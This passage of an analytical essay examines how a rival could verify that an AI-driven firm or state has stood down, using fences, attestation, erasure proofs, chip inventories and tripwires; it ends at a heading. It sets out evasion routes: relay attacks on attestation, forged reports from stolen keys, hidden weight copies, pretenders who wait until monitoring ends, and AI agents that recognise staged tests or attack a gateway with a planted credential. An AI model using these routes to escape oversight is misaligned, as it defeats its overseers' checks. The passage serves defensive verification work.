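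Because of this caution, an honest sender may never get its certificate. A single provider that goes bankrupt or refuses to answer can prevent it. The rival should therefore not treat "indeterminate" as proof of bad faith. Suppose that 60% of honest firms and 90% of pretenders would get this verdict. Its likelihood ratio would be 60/90, or about 0.67, so a rival that started at even odds would still put the probability that the stand-down was real at 0.4. The rival could also relax its other defences but block all traffic from the silent provider, which would limit the damage if the firm were lying.

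### Testing the fences

Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never issues a false certificate if nine assumptions hold. They also built a working version and tested it in 17 cases. In the main comparison, a separate worker process scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it, acknowledged a cancellation, and attempted the action anyway. Two further cases tested whether the fence still worked after a restart, and whether a process that had loaded the ledger before the withdrawal could bypass it.

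| What the operator had done | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled it and retired the authority | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled it, retired the authority and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| Installed a fence, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Rejected |
| Installed a fence, with a process still holding old records | 1 | Rejected |

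The second row is the most relevant to a stand-down. Many senders would announce "We have withdrawn its authority", and in that case it was true, but the action still went through. The worker had scheduled the same action in the first three rows, so the fence caused the difference in outcome.

All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance, including two with missing evidence, which stayed "indeterminate", and two with unfinished work or a job in transit, which stayed "not quiescent". A separately written checker produced the same result in all 17. The researchers then falsified the records in 44 ways, for example by moving a handoff to after the withdrawal. Each time, they recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have exposed the change, but the checker still rejected all 44 falsified versions.

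These results show that the design works as intended on the problems its designers thought of. They don't provide a failure rate, because the cases were not a sample of real shutdowns. The tests also ran without outside providers, and the "actions" were harmless log entries. The trading firm would still have to find out whether its cloud company could install a fence and list every job behind it.

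### What the certificate leaves out

Of Zhu and Wang's assumptions, the one that should worry a receiver most is that the list in the first step includes every route by which the work could take effect. In a stand-down, the sender would probably draw up the list, and a dishonest sender could leave out a single rented machine. Every signature would be valid and every handoff on the list would match, but the omitted machine would go on copying.

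An honest sender can also miss a route. During the intrusion in July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Perez acknowledges that the list of six places omits this channel. Someone listing the agents' channels beforehand would probably have missed it too.

The rival can rely less on the firm's list by controlling access to its own catalogue, since every request has to arrive there. But to recognise the firm's requests, it would have to make all its customers prove who they are, which would drive some honest ones away. The harbour can use a floating barrier across its entrance, which would block a boat regardless of who had sent it.

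A fence also blocks only actions that have not yet taken effect. It cannot erase prices the firm has already copied, and reversing a completed purchase takes a separate transaction. Physical processes are even harder to fence, since retiring the authority for the attack would not disarm the drifting boat.

The certificate also covers only version 7 of the authority. It would remain true if the firm issued version 8 the next morning, so the rival would still want the penalty clause.

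A valid signature shows which provider made a statement, but not whether the statement is true. Zhu and Wang's proof does not cover a provider that invents its records, or an attacker who has taken control of a fence. If the trading firm runs some of the servers itself, it is signing certificates about its own conduct. The rival would then want evidence that the firm has not replaced the fence software on those servers with a program that signs whatever the firm wants.

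## Attestation of the software a machine is running

Attestation is signed evidence from a machine's hardware about the software the machine is running. It could show the rival whether the fence software is still in place. The trading firm could also use it more ambitiously, to show that the program on its server no longer contains the part that copied prices.

### Measuring a program

The method starts with a cryptographic hash, a short number that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Anyone who has examined a program and calculated its hash can therefore recognise an exact copy.

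The firm could easily write software that reports a false hash, so the hash has to be calculated where the firm's software cannot interfere. Many server processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs a program in encrypted memory, out of reach of the machine's other software. The processor calculates the program's hash as the program loads, then signs the hash with a private key held in the hardware. The chip maker certifies the matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not create one. Engineers use the term "confidential computing" for the combination of protected area and attestation.

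The usual names for the parties come from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as an informational document rather than a formal standard.

| Role | What it does | In the software case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The trading firm's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The chip maker |
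| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes of acceptable software | The rival's expert, who has read the program |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A security company, or the rival itself |
| Relying party | Decides what to do about the result | The rival |

The evidence can take two routes. In the "passport" model, the firm sends its evidence to a verifier and shows the signed result to anyone who asks. In the "background-check" model, the firm gives its evidence to the rival, which forwards it to a verifier. A suspicious rival should prefer the background check because it can choose the verifier and knows when the check took place.

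### The trading firm's report

Suppose the firm's old agent had a planner, a component that turned a goal such as copying the catalogue into jobs and started helpers to do them. The firm has written a new program that pays invoices and has no planner. To prove that its server is running the new program, it would go through these steps with the rival:

1. The firm gives the rival the new program. The rival's expert confirms that the planner is gone and calculates the program's hash. The rival now knows what a machine running this program would do, but nothing about the firm's server.
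2. The rival sends the server a random number that it has just chosen, known as a nonce.
3. The server's processor puts the nonce and the hash of the program it loaded into a report, and signs the report.
4. The rival checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. If the signature is valid, a genuine chip produced the report, but it could be any chip of that make, anywhere in the world.
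5. The rival compares the hash in the report with its expert's. If they match, the chip loaded the program that the expert read.
6. The rival looks for its nonce in the report. If the nonce is there, the chip signed the report after the rival chose the number.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the last three steps as the checks a relying party must make.

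The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the firm could run the new program once, save the signed report, go back to the old program and send the saved report whenever the rival asked. A saved report contains an old nonce, and if each nonce has 128 random bits, the firm has practically no chance of having saved a report with the right one.

A signed timestamp could also show that a report is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments have no clock they can trust. The nonce needs no clock, but it does need a connection that works in both directions, which the jammed boat in the harbour case lacks. (A later section covers authenticated signals in battle.)

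A fresh nonce proves only that the signature is recent. The processor may have measured the program when the server started three weeks ago, and the server may have loaded more code since. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns that the machine's operator can add memory to a running protected environment without changing the hash in the report. The usual solution is a chain in which each piece of software checks the next before starting it. ANSSI found that customers could not check the whole chain on any cloud company's confidential virtual machines, although they could build such a chain on hardware they controlled. The rival's expert should therefore look for any way the new program could load another.

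### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows which program the chip loaded, but not whether that program is harmless. If the expert missed a hidden copying routine, every check will still pass.

This limitation matters most when the program is a neural network. A hash can identify all of the network's learned numbers exactly without revealing anything about its goals, but it can prevent a substitution. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors test a model, with attestation then showing that the model in use is the one they tested. Scher and Thiergart add that the tests may miss important properties. The hash also might not cover what the operator tells the model later, so the operator could type in the old goal without changing the hash.

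The firm would do better to attest the software around the network, such as a filter that blocks requests to the rival's catalogue and is short enough for an expert to read in full. As with the Airlock, the rival then doesn't need to know the network's goals, provided that the network can reach outside the server only through the filter.

The firm could still change the software a minute after the chip signs the report. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that designers can narrow this gap but not eliminate it. If the rival sends a new nonce every ten minutes, the firm has up to ten minutes between checks to run different software. A better method is for the attested program to create a secret key inside the protected area and use it to maintain a continuous connection to the rival. If the firm then stops the program to run another, the key disappears and the connection drops, so the rival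 will notice the switch.

This works only if the rival is connected to the machine that produced the report. A server running the old agent could pass the rival's nonce to a second, clean server and send back the clean server's reply. The nonce would not expose this trick, called a relay, because the reply would be fresh and its signature valid. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection and that none prevented relays. The flaw affected real products, including a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, the security company Anjuna replies that the researchers broke a particular way of building the connection, not attestation itself. The distinction is fair, but a receiver has to rely on both the attestation and the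 connection.

Even without a relay, the firm could run the new program on the server it shows the rival and the old one somewhere else. Suppose one pretender in 1,000 could forge a report, but half could move the old program to a machine the rival doesn't know about. If every honest firm can produce a valid report, the report is about 1,000 times as likely if the server is running the new program as if it isn't. But it is only about twice as likely if the firm has stood down as if it is pretending, and stronger cryptography would barely change that second figure.

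### Confidential computing on AI processors

Large AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can now be attested too. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), attesting an Nvidia Hopper GPU shows that Nvidia made the chip and that it is running in confidential mode. The evidence about the software comes from the ordinary processor that controls the GPU, so a verifier needs attestation reports from both processors.

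In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the lack of support for several GPUs working together as the main limitation. That has since changed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models across eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs in one server, with the traffic between them encrypted. With a good configuration, the protection made models run only about 1 to 3% slower. It slowed training by 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

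Attestation now slows a system little enough that an honest firm could leave it on permanently. Refusing to provide it would therefore be more suspicious than when it made a system much slower.

Larger systems need evidence from many servers. *C8s* (2026) proposes a cluster design in which each server adds its GPUs' evidence to its own report, and one service checks them together.

Attestation could also make it harder to run the old agent elsewhere. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE that would let a model run only on approved machines. If the old agent's model had been under such a lock from the start, a copy would be useless on an unapproved server. The public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of real chips, and a lock added now would not affect copies that the firm had already made. (The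 next section covers proof that a machine has erased its memory.)

### From one server to a data centre

A standard attestation report does not show where the chip is. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) add a second signature from a security module that is in the same machine and that the data centre's operator has certified. Together, the signatures tie the program to a particular machine in a known building, so a distant server cannot answer in its place. They built a working version on Google's cloud.

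The design depends on the operator being a disinterested third party with more to lose than gain from tampering. This assumption is reasonable if the trading firm rents its server from a large cloud company, but it is false if the sender owns the data centre, as a state running its own AI project probably would.

If such a state claimed to have halted the project, its rival would need evidence about thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to account for the chips' use. The data centre records what each chip has done, and inspectors check the records, perhaps by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The state then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the inspectors can account for 99% of those, the remaining 72,000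 chip-hours equal 100 chips working all month.

But the accounts cover only the chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

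Searching for hidden sites helps mainly with large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They expect searches for hidden chips to fail before monitoring of known chips does, because breaking an agreement may come to require fewer chips. Even with perfect reports from every declared site, a rival would therefore still have to consider whether a few thousand undeclared chips could continue the project.

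### When the sender controls the building

Confidential computing aims mainly to protect a customer's program from a cloud company's administrators and its other customers. ANSSI notes that chip makers' security guarantees do not cover attackers who have physical access to the machine or who can corrupt the maker or its suppliers. A state that claims to have stood down may have physical access to the machine and be able to corrupt its supply chain.

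SecurityWeek reports that a university team with physical access to servers obtained attestation keys, which also undermined attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of such attacks at under $1,000. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), confirms that the company still considers physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of its protection. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) shows that researchers were still finding such weaknesses in September 2026.

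Someone with a stolen key can sign a false report that passes every check. Collecting reports from more chips may not help, because whoever stole one key can probably steal others in the same way. The extra reports then add nothing, as with the stolen signing key in the first section. If there is a 5% chance that a pretending state can forge every report, even 10,000 reports have a combined likelihood ratio of at most 20.

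If a state controls the building that houses the machine, the receiver should therefore give the machine's report little more weight than the state's own word. The report deserves much more weight if the receiver's inspectors have guarded the machine since before anyone had a reason to tamper with it. ANSSI similarly advises customers who fear their cloud company to use a company they trust, or their own hardware under physical guard. So in a stand-down, attestation can reduce the inspectors' work but probably can't replace them.

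### Trusting the chip maker

Guarding the machine does not help if the manufacturer is dishonest, because the manufacturer installs or certifies the keys and could certify a fake chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that nothing in the design would prevent a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations together.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. If the United States claimed to have halted an AI project and offered reports from their chips as evidence, China would be relying on companies that the American government can pressure. If China made the claim, the United States might trust the signatures, but China might refuse to run secret work on chips that it suspects of leaking information. American allies have concerns too. In a July 2026 talk, Sardar (2026), who led the research on relays, listed trust in foreign chip makers as a threat to Europe's control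 over its own computing. SC Media reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also questions how much sovereignty the technology can provide.

Using several independent verifiers guards against one that makes a mistake or takes a bribe. But all of them would be checking a signature from the same maker's chip, so if the maker has certified a fake, they will all accept it. Rezabek and colleagues' second signature is better here because it comes from the data centre's operator instead of the chip maker. But if both companies answer to the same government, one order could corrupt both.

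Open hardware, whose design anyone can examine, would let experts from both sides look for hidden functions. They would also have to check that the factory had followed the design. If the factory had altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including an altered one, though the inspectors who took the sample apart would still have to recognise it. Sampling might miss a single altered chip among thousands, so it is most useful when cheating would require many chips.

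The two sides could apply this scrutiny to a much smaller amount of equipment. One of Harack and colleagues' schemes combines simple, single-purpose verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. This shared site would run the checks without revealing either side's secrets. Neither side would have to trust every AI chip, but they would have to agree on who builds and guards the shared site.

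Checks from outside the chip avoid much of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, for both sides to examine later. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a model's text output, but it would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run.

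These checks reveal less about the software than attestation does. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reliably identify what a chip is doing if a state were trying to disguise it. Checking that a chip is doing nothing is much easier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require states to switch off their AI chips wherever other checks were inadequate. Inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that the chips stayed off.

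A state that had halted its project completely could accept switching off its chips, and its rival would not need to trust any chip maker. The trading firm could not switch off its chips, because it needs its server to pay invoices. Doing so also would not erase the models stored at the site.

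## Proof that the means to continue are gone

A state that has switched off its AI chips still has its trained models on disk, and the trading firm may still have the program that copied prices. To give up the ability to resume, they have to erase these files and convince the other side that the files are gone.

A device's report that it has deleted a file is weak evidence, because a dishonest owner can program it to send that report anyway. Proof of secure erasure is a test that a device can pass only by overwriting its memory. The verifier, who runs the test, chooses enough data to fill the memory and then asks for random parts of it back. If the prover, who owns the device, can supply each part immediately, the memory has almost no room left for anything else.

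### Filling the memory

In the simplest version, the verifier sends random data until the memory is full. *Memory Wipes*, a 2026 post by samdorey for the engineering company Amodo Design, estimates that filling the memory of a rack of AI servers would take 500 terabytes. Sending that much over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours.

The verifier can instead send a seed, a short random number from which the device calculates the data itself. But a dishonest device could then keep the seed and its old files, and calculate each value only when the verifier asked for it. The test therefore uses values that are slow to calculate:

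1. The verifier sends a fresh seed, which determines a hash function H.
2. The device calculates a long series of values. Each one is a hash of its own number, n, and some earlier values: L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ)). Here p₁ to pₖ are the numbers of those earlier values, and ‖ means writing one after another.
3. The device keeps the values that would be slow to rebuild and overwrites the rest, until its memory is full.
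4. The verifier asks for the values at random locations and rejects any answer that is wrong or late.

Let q be the number of hashes that a cheat can compute in one round trip, the time allowed between question and answer. Let γ be the smallest number of hashes needed to rebuild a missing value. The test is secure only if

q < γ.

Adding processors would not help a cheat much, because each hash in the chain needs the result of the one before it.

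A device with only a few missing values will probably answer any single question correctly, so the verifier has to ask many. If a fraction x of the values is missing, the chance of answering r questions correctly is about (1 − x)ʳ. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, give the example of a device with 100 kilobytes of memory that secretly keeps 6. Its chance of passing 112 questions is 0.94¹¹², or just under one in 1,000.

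The same formula works for an AI model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading openly available models at about 1 terabyte. A state that hid such a model in the 500-terabyte rack would be missing 0.2% of the values, and 3,500 questions would cut its chance of passing to below one in 1,000. At a millisecond each, the questions would take 3.5 seconds.

But an honest rack might sometimes be late too. If it were late once in every 1,000 answers, it would have a 97% chance of being late at least once in 3,500. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a fault. The verifier would do better to ask 20,000 questions and count the failures, because the honest rack would fail about 20 and the cheat about 60.

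### From 61 hours to 43 minutes

Amodo Design measured how long the filling takes on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. The first version of its post left out part of the security requirement, and samdorey later corrected the figures.

In the worked example, a memory of 130 GiB (about 140 billion bytes) holds 4.4 billion values of 32 bytes each. If all of these values belong to one series, the device must calculate 9.1 trillion to get enough slow ones, or about 2,084 for each one it keeps. At 40.9 million hashes per second, that takes more than 61 hours.

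The series doesn't need to be that long. If the verifier allows 1 millisecond for an answer, a cheat can compute 40,900 hashes in that time. γ must be a power of two, and the next one above 40,900 is 65,536. The device can therefore divide its memory into blocks of 65,536 values, or 2 MiB, and fill each block with its own short series. A short series has fewer values to throw away, and the processor can fill many blocks at once. From these tests, samdorey estimates that one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

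The security margin in this example is thin. A processor that computed hashes 1.6 times as fast could rebuild a missing value in time, and the verifier may not know what hardware a state has built. Doubling γ would widen the margin and add only about 13% to the work per stored value, which grows roughly with the square of log₂ γ.

Disks are much slower. Amodo Design's 1-terabyte drive, rated at 4,000 megabytes per second, slowed sharply after the first 12 GiB and took about 1 hour 35 minutes to fill. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disks could take more than 24 hours, although writing to several disks at once might shorten this. The disks matter most in a stand-down because they keep stored models when the power is off, while working memory loses its contents.

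It might be simpler to destroy the disks in front of inspectors. That would also address the risk that a sender that keeps its disks after the test might still recover traces of the old files. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) distinguishes the kind of erasure tested here from permanent destruction, which has to defeat advanced forensic methods.

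The device also has to fill all its memory at the same time. Otherwise, the owner could move a secret file to a second disk while erasing the first, then move it back. Trays that can send each other data have to be filled at the same time for the same reason.

Even then, the test leaves some memory unerased, because the program that runs it cannot overwrite itself. samdorey expects the remainder on a large system to be less than 1 GiB. That is about a thousandth of the size of a large model, but it would easily hold the trading firm's copying program. The verifier also has to know how much memory the device has, because a tray with an undeclared 1-terabyte drive could pass every question and still hold an intact model.

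After the test, the trading firm would still need to pay invoices, so it would have to reload its software from a backup. The backup might contain the copying program, and the rival would therefore want attestation of whatever the firm loaded next.

### Help from another machine

A second machine can defeat the simplest versions of the test by storing the verifier's data and supplying the answers while the device under test keeps its old files. Most earlier methods therefore assumed that the device was isolated, which might require jamming its radio or putting it in a metal cage.

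Bursuc and colleagues show that the device need not be completely isolated. In their model, a helper has unlimited memory and computing power, sees every message, and can even choose what the device stores before each question. The helper's only constraint is that it is too far away to answer within the time limit. They prove that a device with such a helper can pass a single question with a probability of at most roughly the share of the values it has room to store.

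How close a helper must be to answer in time depends on the limit. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a helper 100 kilometres away could in principle answer within samdorey's limit. That limit leaves a good margin against recalculation but is far too long to rule out distant helpers. A limit of 10 microseconds would be better on both counts, because a cheat could compute only 409 hashes in that time and a helper would have to be within about a kilometre.

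A server given even 10 microseconds to respond could still fetch the data from a server in the next rack. According to Cankaya, reading a server's own memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, and fetching data from another server over a fast network takes 1 to 2 microseconds. A timing device very close to the server could in principle detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this over a data centre's network. For now, inspectors would have to unplug the cables that lead out of the site and erase everything inside it together.

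### Seven methods on small devices

Engineers developed these tests mainly to remove malicious software from cheap devices such as sensors. A boat's guidance computer might be similar to these devices. Erasing it to stop a boat travelling at 35 knots would be dangerous, because the boat might run straight on, but harbour staff could ask for the erasure once the four boats that turned back were in port.

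Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven methods on three small processors that communicated by Bluetooth with a laptop about a metre away. These are the best times on two of the processors. The amounts of memory differ, so the times can be compared only within a column.

| How the device gets its data | Share of memory erased | Resists a distant helper | 2 KB on a slower processor | 8 KB on a faster processor |
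|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier sends it (2010) | All, without a formal proof | No | 2.9 s | 23.2 s |
| Verifier sends it (2015) | All, without a formal proof | No | 2.9 s | 23.3 s |
| Device calculates it (2011) | All | No | 10.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Device calculates it (2014) | 1/32 | No | 16.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Verifier sends it (2024) | 90% | Yes | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Device calculates it (2024) | 90% | Yes | 31.1 s | 8.7 s |
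| Device calculates it, lighter version (2024) | 90% | Yes | 18.3 s | 7.2 s |

No method was best everywhere. The fastest method on the faster processor guarantees the erasure of only a thirty-second of the memory. Sending the data worked well on the slower processor but badly on the faster one, partly because the faster processor's more complex Bluetooth system delayed every message.

The three methods from 2024, all by Bursuc and colleagues, used 71 timed questions, enough to guarantee 90% erasure with a one-in-1,000 chance of error. Guaranteeing 99% would take hundreds of questions. The experiments measured speed on a fixed part of each device's memory, so they do not show how the methods would perform against an owner who tried to cheat.

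### Showing that the chips are off

A state that has erased its models could still train new ones, so its rival will also want evidence about the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe two kinds of emergency shutdown, in which the operator either cuts the power to the whole data centre or unplugs only the AI chips.

Cutting all the power to a site is easier to check from outside than cutting only some of it. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. A site with 10,000 of them would need 13 megawatts at full load. If the whole site is drawing less than 130 kilowatts, no more than about 100 chips can be running. But if other computers there stay on, a one-megawatt variation in their demand could hide about 770 chips.

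A meter on the grid connection would miss power generated on site. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce over 100 megawatts, so a state could secretly generate substantial power. Inspectors therefore need to know about every generator, and heat imaging can help reveal one they have missed. A working data centre tends to stay within a narrow temperature range all day, while a building full of dead chips should warm and cool with the weather. However, heat images cannot reliably show which computers are running.

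If the AI chips alone are unplugged, inspectors or cameras inside the facility have to confirm it. The check can be very simple, because AI chips need racks, cooling and network cables to train anything. Chips stacked on a table can't be training, and they would take longer to restart than chips left in their racks. Cameras can then watch for anyone adding, removing or altering chips, and guards can check what passes through the gates. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

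Chips that are powered but idle are much less reassuring, because they can start work again in seconds. Network recording can show whether jobs or results are passing through the site's connections, but a training run that began before the inspectors arrived might need no outside traffic until it finished. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that such recording does not directly prevent secret work inside and aims to stop the results from getting out. The inspectors would therefore also need to measure the chips' power use.

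Barnett regards powering off chips under a rival's inspection as a last resort, because a state that does this also loses the income from running its existing models.

### Copies elsewhere

Suppose the state has erased every disk at the site and stacked the chips on tables. Its rival can be nearly certain about that building and still have no idea whether a copy of the model is stored somewhere else, because a terabyte fits on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

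Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model's weights "an unsolved problem". Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Even if tamper-proof logs covered the whole process, the developer might extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical emissions, which would be easier for the developer than for an outside thief. Someone may also have removed a copy before the monitoring began.

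Harack and colleagues list the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges of checking AI agreements. A single test can show that a server's memory is full of the verifier's data. To prove that no copy of the system exists, inspectors would have to check every place that could hold one, including places they don't know about. Finding one copy would disprove the claim, but it can't be proved by any number of searches that find nothing.

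Searching most of the likely hiding places is weaker evidence that no copy exists than it seems, because the owner may know which places inspectors can reach. Suppose inspectors search 95 of 100 possible hiding places and find nothing. If the owner would have hidden a copy at random, the likelihood ratio is 20 in favour of there being no copy. But an owner who knew which 95 places the inspectors could reach would choose one of the other five. The search would then find nothing whether or not there was a copy, so the ratio would be 1.

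Erasing the declared copies is also a poor costly signal. An honest state loses more than a pretender does, because it destroys its only copy of something very expensive while the pretender destroys a duplicate. The receiver needs a signal that makes the pretender lose more.

### Chips can be counted, but files cannot

Inspectors can sometimes show that few or no chips are missing by comparing the number made with the number found. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. If those factories had made a million chips and inspectors had found 999,000, only 1,000 could be missing, and the inspectors would know this without searching the whole world. They would need reliable production records, however, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central register for the millions of chips already sold.

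How much the missing 1,000 chips matter depends on what the state had given up. Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so the inventory would be good evidence that no such training was under way. Running a finished model takes only a few chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow groups of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to stay outside monitored sites, and the missing chips would be enough for 62 such groups. It is therefore much easier to verify that a state has stopped training than that it has given up a model it already has.

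The inventory method doesn't work for the model itself, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The closest substitute is a record of everything that has left the building. Even a short gap in that record matters, since a terabyte can pass through a 100-gigabit connection in 80 seconds.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes devices that hash the traffic on the site's connections. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the contents. Later, the verifier can require the owner to submit the contents of any part of the record to a secure facility for checking. The owner cannot substitute something harmless, because its hash would not match.

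Suppose a site has sent out 1,000 terabytes since the recording began. A stolen 1-terabyte model would make up 0.1% of that, and by Cankaya's figures, 3,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of hitting part of it. The inspectors would still have to recognise the weights, which the owner could disguise as answers to customers. Cankaya proposes rerunning a sample of the original computations to see whether they produce those answers.

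Data can also leak by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leak.

A site that records its network traffic can produce fairly good evidence that no copy of a model has left since the recording started, provided that guards also stop people from carrying drives out. It cannot record earlier traffic, so a state that may later want to show that it has given up a model would have to start recording before it trained the model.

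None of this shows whether an undeclared site has its own copy or project. The design for recording traffic explicitly leaves undeclared computing out of scope. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for such sites through whistleblowers, interviews, spending records and the whereabouts of the hundreds or thousands of people with the necessary skills. Barnett agrees that a secret project would struggle to recruit leading researchers unnoticed, but warns that tracking them will matter much less if AI systems can do the research.

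A receiver can also settle for making a hidden copy too risky to keep. Cankaya uses the rule that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. If a secret copy of the price catalogue is worth $100,000 to the trading firm, and there is a 10% chance that a former employee will reveal it, a penalty above $1 million should be enough. The rival can also reduce the gain by changing its prices, which makes the old copy useless. A trained model may keep its value for much longer.

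## Tripwires and permissions that expire

The rival cannot prove that the trading firm has no hidden copy of the copying program, but it can watch for anyone using one. A tripwire is a boundary that the receiver monitors to notice if the sender resumes. Some tripwires only report a crossing. For example, radar could monitor a line 12 nautical miles from the harbour and alert the gun crews when a boat crosses it. Other tripwires set off a fixed response, such as guns that automatically fire at anything past the line.

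A lease is a permission that lapses unless someone renews it, so the sender's system stops by default. If each boat's charge stayed armed only while the boat received a newly signed message every minute, a boat that stopped receiving them would disarm itself.

### What a quiet boundary proves

An honest sender and a pretender can both go a day without crossing the line, so one quiet day proves little. But quiet days add up. If a pretender would cross with probability q on any given day, and an honest sender never would, then n quiet days have a likelihood ratio of

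1/(1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 0.05, one quiet day has a ratio of 1.05, but 90 quiet days together have a ratio of about 101, just above the 99 the harbour needed when it started from even odds.

Poor sensors weaken this evidence considerably. If the radar misses half of all crossings, the pretender's rate of detected crossings falls to 0.025 a day, and the ratio for 90 quiet days is just under 10. Accidental crossings also weaken the evidence. If an honest sender would cross with probability f on any day, perhaps because a boat has drifted, the ratio becomes ((1 − f)/(1 − q))ⁿ. With f at 0.01, the ratio for 90 quiet days falls from 101 to about 41.

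### A pretender who waits

The formula assumes that a pretender is equally likely to act on any given day. But a patient one would wait until the harbour had sent its gun crews home. Its q is close to zero while the guns are ready, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 however long the quiet lasts. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the same problem for states, since an aggressive state might be willing to wait years for a decisive advantage in AI.

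The receiver usually won't know how patient a pretender would be. Suppose one pretender in five would wait indefinitely and the rest would cross with probability 0.05 a day. After 90 quiet days the ratio is 4.8, and it can never exceed 5.

The best reply is to keep watching after the countermeasures end, because that is when a patient pretender would act. Suppose the pretender would resume with probability 0.3 a day once the rival had unblocked the firm's accounts. Ten quiet days would then be about 35 times as likely if the system had really stood down as if it were pretending. But the rival can get this evidence only by lifting its countermeasures, so it needs a boundary that leaves time to recover if the system resumes. At the harbour, boats at 35 knots would take about 20 minutes to come in from the line at 12 nautical miles, which is enough if the gun crews need 15 minutes to get ready.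 The rival could gain time by limiting how fast each customer can read its prices. If the catalogue holds 50,000 prices and each customer can see 500 an hour, one account would need 100 hours to copy it.

Waiting can also work against the pretender, because prices go out of date and the ships that the boats were sent to sink may leave. This reply is weaker against a pretender that is only software, because keeping a stored program takes almost no resources.

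The receiver can also keep secret which days it is on guard. If the harbour's guns sometimes look unattended when they aren't, a pretender can't safely act on a day that seems unguarded. This depends on the deception being convincing, and AI agents that recognise tests may also recognise a staged opportunity.

Bait is an easy way to set a tripwire. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes AI agents attacking a computer gateway that offered them a false credential, known as a canary. In one trial, the gateway cut off three agents as soon as each used the canary, 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it. The gateway refused their 58 later requests while other agents kept their access. The attackers exported nothing, but that is poor evidence that the trap prevented exports, because all 90 of their export requests went to a nonexistent address.

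In another trial, an honest agent also used the bait. It already held the correct key, but it found the "leaked" credential, used it instead and lost its access. A receiver who treated every use of the bait as proof of bad faith would have misjudged that agent.

### Permissions that lapse

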